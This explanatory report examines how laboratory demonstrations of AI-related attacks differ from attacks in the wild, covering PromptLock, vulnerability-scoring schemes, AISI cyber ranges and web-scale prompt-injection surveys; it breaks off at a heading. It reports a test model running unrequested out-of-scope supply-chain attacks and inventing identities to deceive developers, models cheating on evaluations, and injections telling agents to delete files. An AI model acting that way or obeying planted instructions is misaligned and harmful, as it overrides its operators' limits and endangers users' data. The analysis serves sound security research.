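# How laboratory demonstrations of AI attacks differ from attacks in the wild, and how to report them

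## What counts as a laboratory demonstration, and what counts as an attack in the wild?

Evidence about attacks that involve artificial intelligence (AI) comes from laboratory demonstrations and from attacks in the wild. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers carry out an attack with permission or on their own systems to learn whether and how it works. An attack in the wild is one that someone uses or attempts without permission against systems or people outside a test. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible under stated conditions, but not whether anyone is using it, how often, or with what harm. The two are easy to confuse, and even specialists who find hostile-looking software sometimes cannot tell whether it came from a demonstration or an attack in the wild.

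PromptLock is an example of this. On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware". Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files, often after copying them, so that criminals can demand payment. ESET had found PromptLock's files on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files for anyone who uploads them. PromptLock contained written instructions instead of the finished attack code found in ordinary ransomware. It sent these instructions to gpt-oss-20b, a freely available OpenAI language model, and ran the short scripts that the model wrote in reply. Those scripts listed the files on the machine, inspected them, copied some out and encrypted them.

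Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built the program under the name Ransomware 3.0 to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack by itself, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking its academic origin. The prototype did not work outside the laboratory. In tests across three environments, the models correctly flagged between 63 and 96 per cent of the sensitive files, and one full run cost about 70 US cents at commercial prices.

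ESET's initial description of PromptLock was more careful than its headline. In the press release, ESET said it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, meaning code written to show that an attack can work, not to be used against real victims. But in the same sentence it said that "the threat it represents is very real", and it went on to describe a possible turning point in how cybercriminals operate. ESET (2025) added in a blog post that nobody had spotted the program in actual attacks. iTnews nevertheless reported that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware by malicious actors, which neither of ESET's texts supports.

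On 3 September 2025 ESET added a correction to its post. It said that the study's researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples, which supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It still maintained that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but not if it means a crime, since there was no victim and no ransom. ESET had also noticed that the payment address in the instructions was reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, so an ordinary extortionist could hardly have collected money sent to it.

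### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner did not intend, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit, or could exploit, before the maker has a fix. A threat actor is a person or group that prepares or carries out attacks with hostile or criminal intent. In a red-team study, testers act as threat actors in a controlled exercise to find weaknesses. Researchers who find a flaw this way commonly practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and publish after a fix or a deadline.

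Defenders learn about attacks in the wild through telemetry, honeypots and indicators of compromise. Telemetry is the records that security products send back from the machines and networks they protect. A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders put online to record attacks on it. Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an attack, such as file hashes or network addresses, that others can use to check whether the same attack reached them. ESET published seven file hashes for PromptLock. Any company can use these to search its own machines for the program, but they could not show who had written it or why.

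AI can be the target of an attack or the tool used to carry it out. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) calls the first "Adversarial AI" and the second "Offensive AI", and notes that academic papers and newspaper articles tend to conflate them. "Attack on an AI system" and "AI-enabled attack" are plainer names. PromptLock is an AI-enabled attack because the language model wrote the scripts and the target was the files on the computer.

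Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, is an attack on an AI system. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI system reading it obeys them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by a US research non-profit, contains a typical demonstration. The security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF. When a user asked Anthropic's Claude, running as an agent with control of a computer, to work with the PDF, the agent ran a command to delete the user's files.

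Some attacks belong to both families because they use AI to deceive an AI system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes a fraud against a Chinese government tax office, which used facial recognition to validate invoices. Criminals stole photographs, animated them with deepfake software so that the faces seemed to respond, and obtained $77 million.

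### A ladder of evidence

There are several stages between an idea for an attack and its widespread use by criminals, and most disputes over reports like ESET's are about which stage the evidence supports. The examples below come from the works already named.

| State of the evidence | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone has described an attack that nobody is known to have carried out | ESET's prospect of malware that changes its tactics on the fly |
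| Test on a model of one's own | Researchers have made the attack work on a system they control | Ransomware 3.0 in the university laboratory |
| Test on a live product with permission | The attack works on a product that customers use, against data or accounts that testers may use | The security firm Zenity extracts customer records from an agent that it built itself in Microsoft's Copilot Studio |
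| Hostile-looking code in a public repository | Someone has found code without knowing its author or purpose | PromptLock on 27 August 2025 |
| Attempt on a real target | A threat actor has tried the attack on people who did not agree to it | An intruder slips instructions to wipe users' files into Amazon's Q coding extension, and a syntax error stops them from running |
| Success with harm | A victim has lost money, data or service | The fraud on the Chinese tax office |
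| Widespread use | Observers have counted many such attacks | No single case can establish this |

An attack's place on this ladder depends on whether the system's owner consented, what the person behind the attack intended, and what the target was. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies nearly the same test to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which civilian federal agencies must fix by set deadlines. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a listing requires reliable evidence that an actor ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission and meant to succeed. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count. Failed attempts count, and so does an attack on a honeypot, because the attacker believed the decoy was a real target.

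When ESET announced PromptLock, it had none of the three facts. It knew of no attacked system, so it could not check whether an owner had consented, and it could only guess at the author's intent. Once the New York group came forward, the same code that had looked hostile counted as a test on the researchers' own system.

LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities had reported a month earlier, used much the same technique as PromptLock, with a language model writing commands on the infected machine. But consent, intent and target all differed. LAMEHUG's operators, whom MITRE identifies as the Russian state-backed group APT28, sent it from a compromised government email account to Ukraine's security and defence sector. It therefore ranks at least as an attempt on a real target.

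An attack's place on the ladder does not reflect its technical quality. Zenity's extraction worked and the wiping instructions in Amazon's extension did not, but the instructions are stronger evidence that somebody wants to do harm. An attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack reached its stated goal, can be 100 per cent in a laboratory even when prevalence, the attack's frequency among the systems, pages or accounts examined, is zero. Only counting can establish prevalence, as the security research team Unit 42 has tried to do for malware. The three facts sometimes conflict, most awkwardly when a researcher's test reaches systems whose owners never agreed to it.

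### How existing schemes mark the difference

Companies can't fix every software flaw at once, so security organisations have long needed to separate flaws that somebody could exploit from flaws that somebody does exploit. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to score the severity of software flaws, has a metric for this. *Exploit Maturity*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces the metric's definitions. In version 4, a flaw is "Unreported" if analysts know of no public exploit code, no attempts to exploit it and no tools that make attempts easier. It is "Proof-of-Concept" if exploit code is public but analysts know of no attempts or tools. It is "Attacked" if someone has reported attempted or successful attacks, or if such tools exist, publicly or privately. Earlier versions gave far less weight to what attackers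 do and mostly graded how reliably the exploit code worked, on a scale from "Unproven" to "High".

A flaw can be rated "Attacked" without a single reported attack, because an exploit toolkit is enough. When analysts lack reliable intelligence, the metric stays at "Not Defined", and the standard assumes the worst case and computes the score as if the flaw were "Attacked", according to the text quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a software library. That assumption is sensible for deciding what to repair, but it would be a mistake to cite the resulting score as evidence that attacks are under way.

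CISA also uses a decision procedure called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which draws the line more strictly. Its guide (CISA, 2022) gives exploitation three values. "None" means no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. "Public PoC" means a proof of concept is public or the method is well known. "Active" requires shared, observable and reliable evidence that threat actors have used the exploit in the wild, with public reporting from a credible source. The later definition in CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* specifies use "by real attackers".

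The value describes present exploitation. CISA warns that it does not predict future exploitation and asks analysts to date their answer. In the agency's decision tree, the most urgent instruction, "Act", appears only under active exploitation, so even a very damaging flaw does not receive it if there is only a public proof of concept.

Neither scheme would have helped with PromptLock. Both grade vulnerabilities, and ESET named none that the program exploited. MITRE's ATLAS comes closer, because it catalogues attack techniques and case studies rather than flaws in particular products. Since September 2025 it has given each technique a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define by the evidence behind it:

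- "Feasible": the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- "Demonstrated": it has been effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- "Realized": a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by these levels. A level applies to the technique as MITRE has defined it, not to every variant. In the July 2026 release, acquiring public AI artifacts is "Realized", while the narrower technique of acquiring public datasets is only "Demonstrated". Readers should therefore check how broad a "Realized" entry is.

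### "Real-world" cases in 2023 and now

These labels address a criticism that Raff and colleagues made in 2023, when they examined attacks on machine-learning systems that the literature presented as "real-world". They took the term to require a setting outside academia, an organisation that did not want the event to happen, and a perpetrator who intended harm, and they found these conditions "often not satisfied".

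They discussed eight cases, most of them from ATLAS. They flagged three as purely academic work: a method of copying a translation model by querying it, a printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition, and a sound that fools speaker verification. They marked another three as vulnerability disclosures, including a way to bypass the Cylance antivirus product. The other two are Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, and the Chinese tax fraud, which is the only one of the eight that was a crime with a reported loss.

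Six of eight is a striking proportion but not a rate, because the cases were selected. The selection left out attacks that relied on human effort alone and added well-known papers that claimed to be practical. The finding of no malice is also narrower than the total suggests. Only the translation model case falls in the paper's category for academics who attack realistic or live systems without malice. For the disclosures, the paper allows that an adversary would have had both the means and a reason to attack.

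They cared about the question because they computed risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and a demonstration gives little evidence of that probability. In their worked example, a model is right 95 per cent of the time and one prediction in a hundred is an attack. If all errors cost the same, a hardened model that stops every attack is worth having only if its own accuracy stays above 94.05 per cent, even before counting the expense of training it. As attacks become rarer, the acceptable loss of accuracy approaches zero.

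ATLAS has grown considerably since then. MITRE counted 33 case studies in September 2025, and a more recent page by a training company, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, gives 68. In an undated fact sheet, MITRE called them "real-world reported case studies", while its Center for Threat-Informed Defense described new cases as based on real-world attacks "or realistic red teaming exercises" (CTID, 2024). But the current data label each case "Exercise" or "Incident". Of thirteen consecutive entries, CS0035 to CS0047, nine are exercises and four are incidents. This sample is too small to represent the whole collection, but it shows that demonstrations still make up a large part of it.

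The four incidents are a mixed group. Two are LAMEHUG and the Amazon extension. The third is SesameOp, an espionage backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI service. Microsoft's incident responders found it on a system where the intruder had been present for months. The fourth is Skynet, a malware prototype that a user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal. It contained a prompt injection meant to make AI-based malware detectors report the file as harmless. Check Point Research, which found Skynet, could not get the injection to work on the models it tried, and the program printed the files it had collected to the screen without sending them anywhere.

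Check Point used the words "in the wild" in the title of its report on Skynet, and MITRE classes the case as an incident by an unknown threat actor. Yet the public facts about Skynet are almost the same as what ESET knew about PromptLock on 27 August 2025: unfinished code on VirusTotal, with no known author or victim. PromptLock's creators came forward within days, but no one is known to have done so for Skynet.

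## How do test conditions differ from what an attacker faces?

Every laboratory demonstration rests on a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants, can reach and can spend. Researchers often have good reasons for their assumptions, since a test needs an affordable budget, a clear end point and an expendable target. But each choice makes the attack easier or harder than it would be outside the laboratory. The table lists common choices and the usual direction of their effect.

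| Condition of the test | Compared with a real attack, the test is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testers give the attacker passwords, inside knowledge or a place on the network | Too easy | A real attacker has to obtain these first |
| Nobody defends the target | Too easy | Real defenders may notice an intruder and shut off access |
| The AI system's safeguards are off | Too easy, if the question is about the public product | An attacker has to get round the safeguards or find a model without them |
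| The builders planted flaws in the target | Too easy | A way in is certain to exist |
| The attacker gets many attempts | Too easy, if a real attacker would get only a few | One lucky attempt counts as success |
| Getting caught costs nothing | Too easy | Real attackers risk their access, their tools and sometimes their liberty |
| The budget is small | Too hard | More time and computing power raise success rates |
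| The model is old | Too hard | Attackers can switch to a newer one |
| No human helps the model | Too hard | A skilled criminal can steer it past obstacles |

Most tests combine several of these conditions, some of which overstate the real danger while others understate it. Readers therefore cannot tell from a success rate alone whether the real danger is larger or smaller than the test suggests.

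### What attackers can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the access attackers have in academic papers with the access companies allow. They gave a 43-question survey to 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked whether outsiders could reach the model's training data, parameters, inputs and outputs, how much of the training data came from public sources, and how many queries a user could submit.

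The team then compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data to make a model perform worse. In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the data so that the model misbehaves when an input contains a chosen trigger. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In model stealing, the attacker copies a model's abilities by querying it. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and attribute inference reveals sensitive characteristics of that data.

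Each of the six attacks was possible against at least one participant in the sample. Nearly half of the participants (48.1 per cent) took models from third parties and trained them further, a practice that many backdoor papers assume. About a third (32.8 per cent) let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but gave them no other access. That is enough for a "black-box" attack, in which the attacker can't see inside the model.

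Other assumptions were too generous to the attacker. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed the attacker could change between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Yet 71.6 per cent of participants said outsiders could not reach their training data, and at most about 11 per cent drew between 10 and 30 per cent of that data from public sources. "White-box" evasion, for which the attacker needs the model's parameters, was possible against only 4.1 per cent of participants' models, compared with 34.6 per cent for evasion that does not require them.

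There was a similar mismatch in the number of queries. The attacks in eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of participants set a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

The last finding is less reassuring than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a model that allows a million. In total, about 24 per cent of participants allowed more than 1,000. The poisoning figures, however, overstate the risk, because a single attacker does not control all the data a company collects from the web, even if that data makes up 60 per cent of its training set.

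The answers also give a limited picture of current risk. Participants reported on their own companies, three quarters of which had their headquarters in Europe or North America. They could describe only the routes they knew about, so true exposure may be greater. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The survey therefore covers models that companies trained or adapted in 2023, and provides little evidence about today's agents that read web pages and run commands. Trials of injections collected from the web test those agents more directly.

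### What repetition does to a success rate

If an attack works on 2 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). Someone who sends thousands of malicious emails needs only one to work. Two papers could therefore report success rates of 2 per cent and 64 per cent for the same attack, if one gives the rate per attempt and the other the rate per set of 50.

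The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the success rate is 2 per cent because one system in 50 has a flaw and the other 49 are sound. Fifty attempts on 50 different systems then have a good chance of finding the flaw, but 50 attempts on one system still have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Readers can't tell which case applies if a paper gives an attack success rate without explaining what counts as an attempt.

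Detection also lowers an attacker's chance of success. If every failed attempt carries a 5 per cent risk that defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good, the chance of success within 50 attempts falls from 64 per cent to about 28 per cent. Most laboratory tests have no such risk because nobody is watching for attacks.

A real intrusion usually takes several steps, all of which must succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, of the time. A demonstration of one step can therefore make a complete attack look much easier than it is. But if the attacker can retry each failed step once without penalty, and the second try is independent of the first, each step succeeds 96 per cent of the time and the chain about 82 per cent, slightly more often than a single step tried once.

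Researchers often repeat expensive tests only a few times, which adds further uncertainty. If a model succeeds in three runs out of ten, the obvious estimate of its success rate is 30 per cent. But the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range of true rates reasonably compatible with a small sample, runs from roughly 11 to 60 per cent, so the test can't establish whether the model fails more often than it succeeds.

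### Targets that somebody built to fall

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, first tested the hacking skills of advanced AI models through chat and later through capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The designers guarantee that a weakness exists, whereas a real attacker can spend weeks on a system with no weakness they can reach. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also describes the challenges as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

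A test can avoid planted weaknesses by using ordinary products. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the company's FrontierCyber suite gives a model current, off-the-shelf software and hardware and a goal that testers can verify, with no planted flaw and no route laid out in advance. This makes a success much harder to dismiss, but a failure is harder to interpret because the product may have no flaw that anyone could have found.

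AISI turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, because single challenges were too simple. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that ends with the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and take software apart to see how it works. It has the standard tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some specialised ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

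In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

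The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The Wilson interval for six successes in ten runs is about 31 to 83 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the interval for three. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes would be split between them at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, while the newer one completed it in three of ten runs.

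Such results can change quickly, partly because a complete attack requires finishing every step. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with about a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each one would finish three runs in ten. Raising that chance to 98.4 per cent would let it finish six. The steps are not equally hard, and a model can try again after a mistake, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can double the rate of complete attacks.

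AISI says the range favours the attacker. Models start with access to the network, so they don't have to break in. The range has no active defenders and lacks defensive tools that companies often use, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

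A built target can also mislead when a model completes the task by cheating. In a post of 21 July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that completes a task may therefore not have carried out the attack the designers intended, and somebody has to read the record of the run to find out.

### A harder range, with some of the defences back

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software on each machine that watches for suspicious activity) and real-time incident response. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", which has only some of these defences.

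Zero Energy simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network separated into corporate, management and research parts, with a dedicated administrator workstation, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection. AISI planted no route through the network. The models had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password, which would give them control of its Windows machines.

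OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The lack of defenders is a bigger problem than the small samples. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76 per cent, but that is still high. More runs would narrow the interval, but they would not show how the models perform against defenders.

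The range had no human or AI defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and included a lot of experimenting, so an alert security team would have had time to notice. OpenAI's safeguards on the model were off, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

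A misconfigured router in the test also made the models' connections appear to come from inside the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials. The result is good evidence that these models can take over such a network from inside, but poor evidence that they can break in from outside.

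Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet connection, so they could not download tools or look anything up, and no human helped them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that the results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their limits. The five hours in the headline comes from the fastest of 12 repeated runs, which cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost $168.

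Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review the range's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The test's lack of defenders is little reassurance to an organisation that runs old software and has nobody watching its alarms.

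### Conditions that hide part of the threat

Limits on how much text a model may process are the clearest example of a condition that makes a model look weaker than it is. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each task in its suite of short hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this cap and the simple software through which the model acts understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and when AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

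The Last Ones allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and AISI still expects that a larger budget would improve the results. A failure within a fixed budget therefore doesn't show that the model would fail with a larger one. A criminal with a valuable victim may be willing to pay for many more tokens, and a state certainly can.

Published failures also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on the Zero Energy range would have suggested that the range was safe, but the next generation of models from the same developer succeeded every time. Attackers do not always have the newest models, and the most capable ones have safeguards. But anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the maker's supervision, and by mid-2026 AISI had found that two leading ones were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025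 the gap had been six to ten months.

The effect of testing models without human help is harder to measure, but some evidence comes from defensive work. *When AI leaves the lab*, the UK government's report on using advanced models to look for flaws in its own software, reports that the best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a structured process and keeping an expert involved in anything that mattered. With the right setup, many models just below the frontier scanned code about as well as the best ones. The report didn't test whether this also holds for attackers, but it plausibly does. If so, a test of one model working alone understates what a skilled person could do with that model, or even with a cheaper one.

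### The 29.2 per cent

In September 2026 AISI published a result that is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and watched for a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder adds hostile code to software so that it reaches everyone who installs it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The software was outside the scope of the task, and nobody had asked for the attack. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

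Every target was simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers, the separate programs that OpenAI uses to detect and block hacking. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed the unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, whereas a human supervisor might have refused.

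AISI had a sound reason for switching the classifiers off. In an account of an earlier evaluation, OpenAI explains that the institute disabled them to measure the model's underlying capability. If the classifiers had blocked every attack, AISI would have learned something about them but almost nothing about what Astra would do without them. The public, however, uses a product with several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the model's trained refusals, the classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abuse.

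The 29.2 per cent figure is the share of runs in which an unprotected model, in one simulated situation, did something that nobody had requested. It does not measure the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack someone, or the rate at which criminals could make it do so. Leaving out the words "unprotected" and "simulated" would make the result sound like a different and much more alarming event.

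Test conditions can bias results in either direction. AISI said its main difficulty was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. That could have made the model more careful or more reckless. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so ambiguous wording can't explain all of the behaviour.

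The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute figure, because an artificial setting distorts the difference between two models less than it distorts either model's rate. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed these attacks between four and five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. How much protection safeguards provide also depends on the attacker. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a system's protections across many requests, even against the best-defended systems. For an attacker with such a technique, a test without classifiers may be closer to reality than a test with them.

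### Twenty-five minutes against two days

A comparison can mislead even when both of its numbers are correct. In 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that AI had made a ransomware attack 100 times faster. Its researchers had completed a simulated attack with AI in 25 minutes, and they compared this with an average of two days in real incidents. The arithmetic is correct, since two days (2,880 minutes) is about 115 times as long as 25 minutes.

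The calculation divides a figure from real attacks by one from a laboratory. Real intruders may wait for a weekend, explore a network they have never seen, move slowly to avoid alarms or pass their access to another gang. A simulation can leave out all of these delays, whether or not the attackers use AI. The factor of 115 therefore combines the effect of AI with that of running the attack in a laboratory.

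To separate the effect of AI from that of the laboratory setting, the same team would have to run the same simulation with and without AI. If the run without AI hypothetically took two hours, the laboratory setting would account for a 24-fold difference and AI for a 4.8-fold one, which multiply to the same 115. If it took 50 minutes, AI would only have halved the time.

AISI's human benchmark for The Last Ones allows a fairer comparison because it covers the same network that the models attacked. Even that benchmark's 20-hour figure is an estimate of how long a person would need, not a measured time.

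## How much of the prompt injection shown in laboratories is found in the wild?

Indirect prompt injection is a good test of how far a laboratory attack has spread, because anyone can search public web pages for planted instructions. Research on it grew rapidly from 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* that text on a web page could redirect Bing's chat assistant. They also described how attackers might use the method to steal data. Later researchers built standard tests, such as AgentDojo, in which AI agents encounter hidden instructions while doing office tasks. But *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) points out that this earlier research used curated data or simulated environments and did not establish whether anyone was planting such instructions on real sites.

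The first prompt injections found outside the laboratory were modest. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" prompts in their résumés, website owners who told AI scrapers to stay away, and academics who reportedly hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers.

### Google's sweep of the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. The archive skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying, so it lacks most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X.

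Software first searched for pages containing well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results. The last two stages were essential because most of the raw hits came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them.

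Most of the genuine injections had little to do with crime. Some site owners played pranks, such as hiding an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others added guidance for AI summaries, promoted their own businesses or told agents to keep out. One site tried to lure agents to a second page that sends endless text, which would waste the agents' time and their operators' money.

Google classed attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it printed was a website author's experiment. Some sites contained commands to delete everything on the user's computer, but Google thought the one it examined was unlikely to work. It also looked for the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025 and did not find them in significant numbers. It concluded that attackers had not yet used that research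 at scale.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, which Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes as "a sharp uptick". Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33, which chance could easily produce, or from 2,500 to 3,300. The monthly archives also differ in size, and Google did not say whether it had adjusted for that. The figure suggests growing interest in the attack, as Google argued, but does not show how common it is.

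### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They found 27,860 matches, reviewed them, mostly in groups of similar cases, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for an AI system. More than half of the matches were false alarms.

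The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. These pages came from only 285 hosts, about 11 in every million hosts, because one site can repeat the same instruction on hundreds of pages.

Attacks are even rarer than eight in a million. Site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the injections themselves, often in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that third parties had put on a platform, such as job postings. Only 1.8 per cent, or 220 injections, were in comments and similar contributions, where a stranger can plant instructions on somebody else's site.

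The wording of an injection is a better guide to its motive than its location, because criminals can run websites too. To study motives, Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 8,894 aimed to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense such as random numbers. About 4,100 tried to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 tried to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Some injections had more than one purpose. Only 13 tried to extract secrets and 157 contained destructive commands, so the kinds of attack that make laboratory demonstrations alarming account for about 1 per cent of the collection.

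Many of the injections were also old. The Internet Archive had saved some of these pages a year earlier, and about two thirds of those saved copies already contained an injection. That age is more consistent with a site owner's standing policy or an old joke than with a criminal campaign.

### Whether the injections work

The same team tested whether these injections affect current models. They took 100 different injections, each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, the page's HTML code, the server's full raw response, and a "snapshot" of the page's structure as a browser displays it. The researchers read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had obeyed the injection instead of writing the summary.

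The models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest on plain text, at 3.9 per cent across all models and 8 per cent for the smallest ones. It was 1.1 per cent for HTML and for snapshots, and 0.2 per cent for raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to structural clues. HTML can show that a sentence is invisible or in a comment, but after conversion to plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page.

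The rates for HTML and raw responses may also be low because many of those runs failed. These formats are long, and some models could not process that much text, so 20.3 per cent of the HTML runs and 25.8 per cent of the raw-response runs ended in errors. Excluding the failed runs would raise the rates only to about 1.4 and 0.3 per cent. But the true rates could be somewhat higher, because the small models, which followed injected instructions most often, also had the most trouble with long inputs. Only 3.5 per cent of the snapshot runs failed, so they provide cleaner evidence, and the models still rarely followed the injected instructions in them.

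A rate of 1 per cent matters when an instruction stays online for years, because if a thousand AI systems read the page, about ten will follow it. But the models could only write summaries. They had no tools for sending money or deleting files, and a strange summary does much less harm than a theft. The rates also don't measure what a skilled attacker could achieve, since most of the injections in the sample came from people who put little effort into them.

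### What a keyword search misses

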